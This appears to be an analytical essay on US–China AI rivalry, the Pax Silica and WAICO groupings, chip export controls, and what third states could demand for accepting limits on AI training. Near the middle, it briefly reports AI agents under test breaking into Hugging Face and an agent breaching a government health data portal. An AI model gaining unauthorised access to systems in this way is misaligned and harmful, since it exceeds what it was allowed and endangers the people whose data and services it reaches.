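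Brazil is in a similar position to Indonesia, since it has minerals, a large domestic market and plentiful renewable power. It does a lot of business with American cloud companies, and China is its largest trading partner. Indonesia and Brazil gave up little by joining WAICO, and Washington gave them no reason to stay out. Singapore did stay out and still faced the November licence requirement, so the other two would have had little to gain from leaving.

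AidData has found official Chinese grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, Business Standard reports. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the largest recipients. This spread suggests that much of the money does not depend on an American counter-offer, and that a government can receive it without the two powers competing over that country.

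### The draft letter to 35 signatories

Reuters reported on the draft letter on 14 August 2026. According to its account in The Indian Express, the State Department had addressed the letter to the 35 countries that signed an "AI Opportunity Statement", an expression of shared aims, in June. They included Pax Silica members and others that wanted closer ties with Washington.

The draft called the Pax Silica declaration a commitment that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and urged governments to "choose deliberately". It did not mention China or WAICO, but a US official told Reuters that the aim was to tell countries they had to choose, and that it was hard to see how a trusted partner could also join an initiative designed by China.

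The threatened penalty was exclusion from Pax Silica. Members can take part in shared investment projects but have no right to chips, so an excluded country would formally have lost little. The threat is more serious for a country that also needs export licences. The passages that Reuters published do not make licences conditional on leaving WAICO, but Kazakhstan had already seen a supercomputer delayed by the lack of a licence and could guess that the two issues were connected.

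Washington would also have something to lose by expelling Kazakhstan, because it wants Kazakh minerals to reduce its dependence on China. It could still buy Kazakh uranium, but joint projects for new mines and processing plants would be harder to arrange.

Helberg had suggested a way round this in January, before WAICO existed. Asked about partners with close ties to China, including Kazakhstan, he distinguished minerals from semiconductors and said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity". Washington could therefore keep Kazakhstan as a supplier of minerals and be stricter about data centres. Each power might then get what it wanted most from Kazakhstan without having to outbid the other, as with the divided object in Bernheim and Whinston's example.

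It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when it would be sent. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* described it as unsent and open to change. The department would not comment on the leak, but it took a similar position publicly in October, when it told the Associated Press that no country "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a rival vision of AI could count as a trusted member of the American grouping.

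This wording could help Kazakhstan. The draft ruled out membership in WAICO, which is easy to check, whereas "substantively engaging" leaves officials to decide how much cooperation is too much. Kazakhstan might keep a nominal seat in WAICO and remain a trusted partner, while a country that never joined but worked closely with China might not qualify. The vaguer test also lets Washington avoid expelling a partner it would rather keep.

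In August the Chinese embassy answered that politicising technology would stifle progress and serve nobody. In October it told the Associated Press that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". Neither statement contained a new offer to the countries under pressure. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, repeated Xi's July promise of 5,000 training places.

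On 16 October, two months after the leak, Beijing proposed export rules that would give WAICO members a new benefit, easier access to some Chinese technology. The offer may have been meant to make membership worth keeping. But the same draft would also restrict exports of the best Chinese models, so part of the benefit is relief from a new Chinese restriction.

### How the recipients responded

Central Asian governments did not rush to comply. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) cites an 18 August agreement between the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences to build an AI platform for research. The two academies had probably been negotiating since before the leak, so the agreement is weak evidence of defiance, though it does show that the leak did not make Kazakhstan cancel.

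Uzbekistan, which had joined WAICO and wanted more American investment, was more direct. On 24 August a presidential aide, Bobur Khodjaev, said that American companies had the most advanced chips and models while Chinese open models were much cheaper, and that his country would like access to both. Wanting both makes sense for a country that mostly wants to use AI, but a government that runs Chinese models on American chips has two suppliers that do not compete with each other.

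RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both groupings two months after the leak. Kazakhstan's deals with both powers were going ahead in late November. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan seeks higher oil output capacity estimate*, a review of foreign news coverage, reports that the American company Amazon Leo and China's Shanghai Spacecom both expect to start selling satellite internet there in 2027. They would join two Western operators already in the market. Kazakhstan may find it easier to play suppliers against each other in satellite internet than in AI chips, since each company can provide the whole service.

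No government is known to have left either grouping because of the draft, and Washington has not announced an expulsion. Both groupings have grown since their founding, with Italy joining Pax Silica in July and WAICO going from 29 signatories to 38. Singapore said in the autumn that it was considering WAICO. If it joined, Washington would have to apply its test to a wealthy founding member of Pax Silica with an important port and a large chip industry. Kazakhstan would then be at less risk of expulsion, because Washington could hardly expel it for belonging to both groupings while allowing Singapore to do the same.

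### An invitation to Brussels

China has reportedly tried to recruit the EU, a much larger member of the American grouping, to WAICO. According to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az, which cited unnamed sources of the Brussels publication Rapporteur, Beijing invited the European Commission to join, and the Commission told national experts about the invitation. The EU had already signed up to Pax Silica as a bloc, and none of its member states belonged to WAICO.

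If the report is right, Europe would have more to bargain with than Kazakhstan does. It has a large market, influence over technical rules, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Excluding the EU would damage a supply-chain grouping far more than excluding a mineral producer would. Beijing would gain a member that could make WAICO's standards matter to American companies selling in Europe.

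But an invitation takes little effort to send, and this one reportedly came without any published offer of chips, money or easier trade. China may have expected Europe to refuse and wanted others to see it do so. The EU could still use the invitation in talks with Washington, but only if American officials believed it might accept. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that Germany and Britain can distance themselves much from the United States, because they need access to American data centres and chips. The Commission has a similar problem because it depends on the same suppliers.

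### Whether any of them raised a price

The evidence that a rival offer improved the terms is weakest for compute, where it would matter most. The UAE received by far the most chips, after it had given up its Chinese equipment. Malaysia disowned its Huawei project and received much less. In neither case is China known to have improved its offer and forced Washington to match it. Kazakhstan's larger deal with Firebird is still partly a plan, and cheap electricity explains it at least as well as competition with China does.

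Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, is more optimistic about what he calls "swing countries". He argues that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies, and that this gives the countries in between more power. That is plausible when they want prestige, training or investment. A seat next to Xi is valuable to a Kazakh president, and China has little reason to offer one to a country already safely on its side. But Beijing's attention does not make Washington offer more unless Beijing can supply something Washington would otherwise withhold.

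Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Indonesia and Brazil have mostly kept both the American and Chinese options open. This still has value, since a country that can already run Chinese models will suffer less if an American company suspends its service. It has also done them little harm so far, because Washington has threatened Pax Silica membership but not access to chips. A confidential promise or threat could change this assessment, just as Bhabha's private flexibility on safeguards changed the assessment of India's public refusals. The Americans who negotiated with Astana in June may have recorded why they moved when they did, but any such records are not public.

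## What AI restraint could cost, and which states could refuse

No third state promises to cap the size of its training runs in the published terms of the AI deals of 2025 and 2026. Washington used chips and investment to secure alignment and supply from the UAE, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, while Beijing used prestige and places on training programmes to recruit members for WAICO.

Of the terms in these deals, enforcement would carry over most directly to an agreement on AI restraint. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, American officials deciding on chip licences for the five newly restricted countries will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. Better policing may therefore earn easier access to chips, which is roughly the exchange a restraint agreement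 would need. But Washington currently wants the policing to keep compute from China, so Beijing has strong reason to undermine it. If both powers accepted limits, both would want the policing, and a third state could no longer expect one of them to help it escape the other's demands.

A state that signed a restraint agreement would still depend on American chips and promises. But it could not expect to earn money as the UAE did, by giving up one power's equipment for the other's, because neither power loses a partner to the other when a state promises not to train a powerful model.

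### What each group of states could sell

A state can demand more for its consent if it could badly undermine the agreement by staying out, and it will want more if it would lose a lot by joining. On that basis, third states fall into four groups, though some belong to more than one.

| Group | What it could withhold | What it would lose by agreeing | Inducement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly users of AI (Kenya, Laos) | Votes and future compliance | Little now, more as training gets cheaper | Guaranteed models and compute, yearly payments, a vote on changes to the limit |
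| Hosts and resource owners (Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Brazil) | Sites, power, minerals, entry for inspectors | Income from large training customers | Chip licences, compensation for lost business |
| Chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan) | Chips and the machines that make them | Sales and research | Guaranteed orders, security promises, a council seat |
| Possible near-frontier developers (South Korea, France) | A halt to their own training runs | A domestic industry and some independence | Lasting access to the best models, security promises, a council seat |

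Most states are in the first group. They have few chips and no frontier developer, so they can offer little today, but training is getting cheaper. By the arithmetic of Scher and colleagues, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times their proposed limit, would take just under twelve days on 100,000 H100s costing $3 billion. If the computation needed for the same result kept falling threefold a year, then after four years about 1,200 of those chips could get that result in the same time. They would cost $37 million, which many governments that could never afford $3 billion could pay.

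The powers would therefore do best to buy the promise now, while it looks almost worthless. A user state would do better to ask for renegotiable yearly payments than for a single sum. It also has good reason to want a vote. Only the council can amend the draft, so Washington and Beijing could tighten the restriction later without asking the states that had accepted it. The council would come under pressure to do so, because a limit fixed at 10^24 FLOP would permit more capable systems every year unless the draft's ban on efficiency research worked.

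States that host data centres can take in developers who want to escape a limit on training runs, and they can keep inspectors out. If they accepted the limit, they would lose business. Kazakhstan expects its planned data centre to earn at least $3 billion a year. If a third of that came from training runs above the limit, restraint would cost Kazakhstan at least $1 billion a year. It could still earn the rest by running existing models.

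A host state has less bargaining power when American companies own its data centres. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if approved American operators ran the data centre and its cloud, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Washington can order such an operator to stop a training run whether or not the host agrees. But Washington needs the host's help to stop runs on locally owned chips and to find hidden ones, so a country that owns its compute has more to bargain with than one that only rents out land. Offering minerals may add little bargaining power. Brazil had already offered minerals in exchange for chips, according to The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026), when Washington put it on the November list.

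States in the chip supply chain could help or harm an agreement the most. Brookings describes how the American industry depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, optics, wafers, measuring equipment and memory. If these suppliers released only tracked chips and machines, inspectors would only have to find the chips that already exist. The suppliers would probably lose sales, and the draft would also suppress research on better AI chips, so guaranteed orders would be a natural way to pay them.

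Some states care more about protection. Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, makes almost all leading AI chips and fears an attack by China. It could ask Washington for a firmer promise of defence, but China would hardly sign a joint agreement containing that promise. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed both AI and Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Officials in Taipei have reason to worry that a deal on AI might also cover Taiwan.

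South Korea is in both the third and the fourth group. Its science ministry says four Korean models from the first half of 2026 have joined Epoch's list of notable models. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, whose cluster could exceed the draft's limit within a day. Such countries would have to stop projects already under way, and would want the best models in return. After the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they would probably also want copies that no foreign government could switch off, but an agreement against the spread of powerful AI would try to prevent such copies.

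### Paying in models, compute, money and votes

The "Chips for Peace" proposal in Hatz's review would give cooperating countries a share of AI's benefits, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues mostly lets them keep buying chips. For a user state that buys few chips, a share of the benefits could be worth much more than permission to keep buying them.

AI models are the cheapest benefit to share, but free Chinese models already meet many ordinary needs. A state given access to the best closed models would gain only their lead of a few months over the free ones, plus some assurance that its access would continue.

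Compute is scarcer and so worth more. If the powers reserved 1% of the world's AI chips for 150 states, each state would get about 1,100 H100-equivalents, based on Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million worldwide. These would be worth some $34 million at the 2025 price. That would be generous to a country with almost none, but it would also be enough compute to reach the draft's training limit in under eleven days. Each state would therefore gain the capability it was promising not to use. Atoms for Peace had the same weakness when it helped India towards plutonium.

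The powers could offer hours on monitored computers elsewhere instead of chips, since a state cannot save up rented hours for a secret project. But the supplier can end the rental at any time, so this option is the least reliable for the state, though the safest for the powers. Keeping inspected chips on the state's own soil would divide the risk between the two sides, and the state could at least keep running its hospitals' models during a dispute.

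Cash payments would be simpler. A 1% levy on AI capital spending, which Epoch estimates at nearly $1 trillion a year, would raise about $10 billion. Split equally among 150 states, that is about $67 million a year each, more than the $47 million that China gave the average low-income African country in Hernandez's data. That sum would matter to small states but not to South Korea or the UAE. Equal shares would also overpay states that would have signed for less, which is why Verdier argues for adding private deals to a uniform treaty. Yearly payments would help with enforcement because the powers could stop paying a state that cheats, but they could also stop paying one that complies.

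A vote costs the powers no money, but they would give up some control over the limit. The vote also has to be in a body with some authority. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes how slowly the UN made rules for cyberspace. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on eleven norms, which were voluntary and still are. The article concludes that such norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part, and that AI changes too fast for a process that long.

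### Refusing with the other power's help

Turning to a rival supplier is the most direct way to refuse, and China has enough chips to equip at least one country. The 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia's disowned project could together reach the draft's limit in less than twelve days, even if each did only a third of the work of an H100.

The supplier would also have to protect the buyer from punishment. For now that punishment means American trade measures, but under the draft it could mean sabotage or strikes. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing objected to the November rule and that its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But China was defending its own access to chips, and it has not publicly offered to compensate Malaysia or Brazil for what they might lose.

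Many states already have American chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule can apply to these too. A data centre that starts renting large amounts of compute to a Chinese company years after buying its chips will need permission. For existing operators who don't get permission, BIS has announced a penalty of restricted future exports, which would leave their installed chips working.

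The United States therefore has the most control over a country's next chip purchase. Trade restrictions will deter a government that expects to need new chips every year much better than one that already has a thousand suitable chips and wants to train a single system above the limit. The second government can accept being cut off afterwards, and it is the more dangerous of the two if the fears behind the agreement are right.

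### Refusing with models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models protect a state against a different threat, the withdrawal of a foreign company's model. The Indian Express points out that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that any regime governing only Western developers would not cover these models.

A state could use downloaded models without refusing restraint as a whole, because the draft lets members run existing models while limiting training. The downloads would defeat an agreement mainly if the models were above the limit, since copies could spread to any country willing to host them. Otherwise, they would make access to models a weaker inducement, but the state would still depend as much as before on chips to train better models.

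China might also stop publishing its best models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, a July 2025 commentary, argued that serious misuse could force even China to cut back, but that China was still too far behind in chips and models to restrict exports. Fifteen months later, Beijing proposed to license exports. If it does, states will keep the copies they already have, and under a limit that actually stopped progress at the frontier, those copies would stay nearly as good as any other model. Relying on open-weight models is therefore most valuable to a state when the agreement works as intended.

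### Refusing together

Third states have already acted together to ask for limits on AI. In September 2026, days before Xi's visit to Washington, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN. According to the Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), they called for mandatory testing with outside review, common standards, and incident reports between governments. They also asked the UN to consider a body, loosely modelled on the IAEA, that could verify compliance. Norway and Finland led the group, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the UAE also signed, but the United States and China did not.

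The signatories had their own reasons for wanting limits, and cited the July attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government that has publicly asked for limits can hardly present accepting them as a great sacrifice, so the call probably reduces what its signatories could demand in return. They can still make their consent depend on whether the two powers accept the same rules, as India did when it demanded equal safeguards under the NPT.

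India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign the call. All four have AI industries or positions in the chip trade that a strict limit could damage, which fits Verdier's view that the states with most to lose are the hardest to satisfy. But Germany and Canada also have AI developers, and they signed. In his speech to the UN General Assembly, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised leadership on a global AI agreement, so Britain's absence from the call is poor evidence that it would refuse restraint.

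The risk of punishment is a good argument for the view that only a coalition of such states can bargain. The Dutch government could stop exports of ASML's machines alone, but it would need partners to withstand the retaliation that might follow. Brookings expects Washington to respond even to a cautious coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea with licence conditions on chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties, or measures under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions for reasons of national security. Members could prepare by keeping shared stocks of chips, making it easy to move work between data centres, and promising to buy from one another.

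Money is the first difficulty. Brookings estimates that a serious effort in industrial AI alone would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could provide tens of billions. A new EU budget needs the agreement of every member state, and members still compete over who will host the computers. The State Department's draft letter also objected to "duplicative initiatives", which could cover even a coalition unconnected to China.

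A coalition would also struggle to keep its members. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea refused together, Washington could offer each a separate deal to leave, and the last to settle would face the sanctions alone. South Korea depends on American troops, Japan on an American alliance, and all three want American chips. Brookings itself advises against using their place in the supply chain as a weapon, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Such a coalition may be able to win a seat, or an exemption for industrial models. An outright refusal would require its members to stay united for years, even though each could settle separately.

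User states would gain even less from it, because they want to catch up and don't supply machines that others need. India has long argued that AI rules must not freeze the gap between countries, but a club of rich producers could easily accept that gap.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Third states would have the least room to bargain if the United States and China dealt with them jointly, and the two have begun to talk since September. At the Washington summit, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held about eight hours of preparatory talks in New York.

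The US–China AI incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. One likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Neither step would require anyone to build less AI.

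Future talks could come closer to restraint. Bessent said they could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. An agreement to keep such capabilities from non-state actors would probably require both countries to withhold some models from everyone. In November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

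Trump has ruled out a slowdown, however. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up US technology to China. On 16 November, three days before he met Xi again, his administration issued the new chip rule.

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, which would continue (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails". He told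 Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control.

The commentator Gideon Rachman wrote in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that nothing of significance was agreed at the Shenzhen summit between the American, Chinese and Russian presidents. That is about right for third states, since neither Washington nor Beijing has announced any promise about which models or chips it would withhold from them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

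Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily that China would welcome the United States into WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Acceptance would have changed the position of every state between the two powers. Washington could no longer have told Kazakhstan to leave a body that the United States had itself joined, and the two powers would have had a place to agree on common terms for the other members. But the invitation came in a newspaper article, and it fits badly with American policy. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected centralised international control of AI before the UN Security Council. China could also gain from an American refusal, which would make it look like the more open of the two.

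### The price under rivalry and under joint limits

The talks could lead to any of three situations, or stay where they are, which is close to the first.

| | Open rivalry | Joint limits, continued competition for influence | Full joint dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the powers ask third states for restraint? | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Would either supply a state that refused? | Yes, as far as it could | Not above the limit, at least openly | No |
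| Who could charge most? | States whose alignment both want | States that both want as friends | States in the chip supply chain |
| Who could refuse? | Almost any state | States with chips in hand or a friend on the council | States with leverage on another matter, or a hidden cluster |

Under open rivalry, the US and China have little interest in paying third states for AI restraint. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", and a government that holds this view will pay other states not to help its rival before it pays them to join it in holding back. A third state can then easily refuse a general limit, because neither power is seriously asking for one, but it also earns nothing by offering to accept one. If one power did try to buy restraint alone, it would have to compensate the state for giving up whatever the other power was willing to supply.

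In the second situation, both powers have accepted a limit and want everyone else to accept it, but they still compete for friends by offering chips that the limit permits. A third state would lose 3 by accepting the limit, and each power would offer up to 6 in permitted chips for that state's friendship.

If both powers offer those chips only to states that sign, a state that signs gains 6 from the chips, loses 3 by giving up its freedom to train, and comes out 3 ahead. It will sign without being offered anything more. But if one power offers the chips whether or not the state signs, the state can take the 6 and keep its freedom to train, so it will sign only if someone offers another 3. That raises the total the state receives for signing from 6 to 9, and each power would prefer that the other provide the extra 3.

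The two powers would therefore need to agree both on the limit and on denying favours to states outside it, and each would be tempted to make exceptions for its friends. The draft's table of trade rules denies those states chips, but not aid, loans or diplomatic support. Each power could also use its veto over challenge inspections to protect a friend. A state that one of them badly wanted to keep as a friend could probably sign, receive its chips and comply only loosely.

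Full joint dealing removes these exceptions. A user state would then receive little more than enough to cover its loss, and less if the powers threatened to punish it. It would gain some reassurance because its neighbours would also be holding back. In AI, the two powers would need cooperation from the chip-making countries as suppliers. Like France in the South Korean case, these suppliers might do better under full joint dealing than under rivalry, while the states that buy from them might do worse.

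Some states could still refuse restraint even if the United States and China dealt with them jointly. Pakistan's nuclear programme benefited from the United States' need for help in Afghanistan, and a state with an important base, strait or mineral could benefit in the same way. A government could also hide a small cluster of AI chips, since joint dealing would not make the chips easier to find.

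### Brokers and dependants

Some scholars think that states in the middle can gain by helping to write the rules. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", which have both technical capacity and freedom to manoeuvre between the powers. Tran argues that governments have come to rely on certificates, audits and disclosure because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. A country that is good at these and trusted by both powers could become a go-between. It can delay choosing between them, align with different powers on different subjects, or propose standards that both can accept.

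The Tribune compares the US–China AI incident channel to the hotline of 1963, which worked because Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. No such shared definition exists for AI. The newspaper wants India to use the rivalry now to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold", before the two powers settle the terms between them. The threshold matters to third states because one at 10^24 FLOP would stop Japan's industrial models, while one at 10^26 would not.

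A broker needs two parties that want a deal and cannot reach it alone. Washington and Beijing have set up their own channel, and India is not part of it and did not sign the September call. Singapore has as good a claim as any state to be a trusted go-between, yet the November rule still put it on the list of five. Tran does not assume that a country's position in the network automatically gives it leverage. The argument for brokers is stronger as a claim that they can shape the wording of an agreement than as a claim that they can get something in return.

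AI Frontiers argues, by contrast, that middle powers control neither the compute nor the leading models on which all their strategies depend, and that low-income countries have even less to bargain with. If the United States and China withhold their best systems, other states will have to choose a patron and earn its trust by guarding data centres and enforcing export controls. Business Standard reports that Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" but that her country was in a "very precarious spot". The first responses to American chip controls have been mild. When news of earlier draft controls appeared in July 2025, Thailand said it was waiting for details and Malaysia asked for clear and consistent policies.

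Dependence on suppliers explains much of what has happened in the chip trade, and it might decide a bargain over chips alone. But AI restraint also requires a state's officials to register every cluster above 16 H100s, notice unusual power use, open suspicious buildings and prosecute the owners, and a supplier cannot secure that work by withholding goods. Washington can frighten a government into signing an agreement, but it would have trouble making that government's officials search thoroughly. A state that feels cheated can keep poor registers and answer inspectors slowly without ever openly refusing. If the United States and China want the search done well, they have a reason to offer something in return, even when they could get the signature without concessions.
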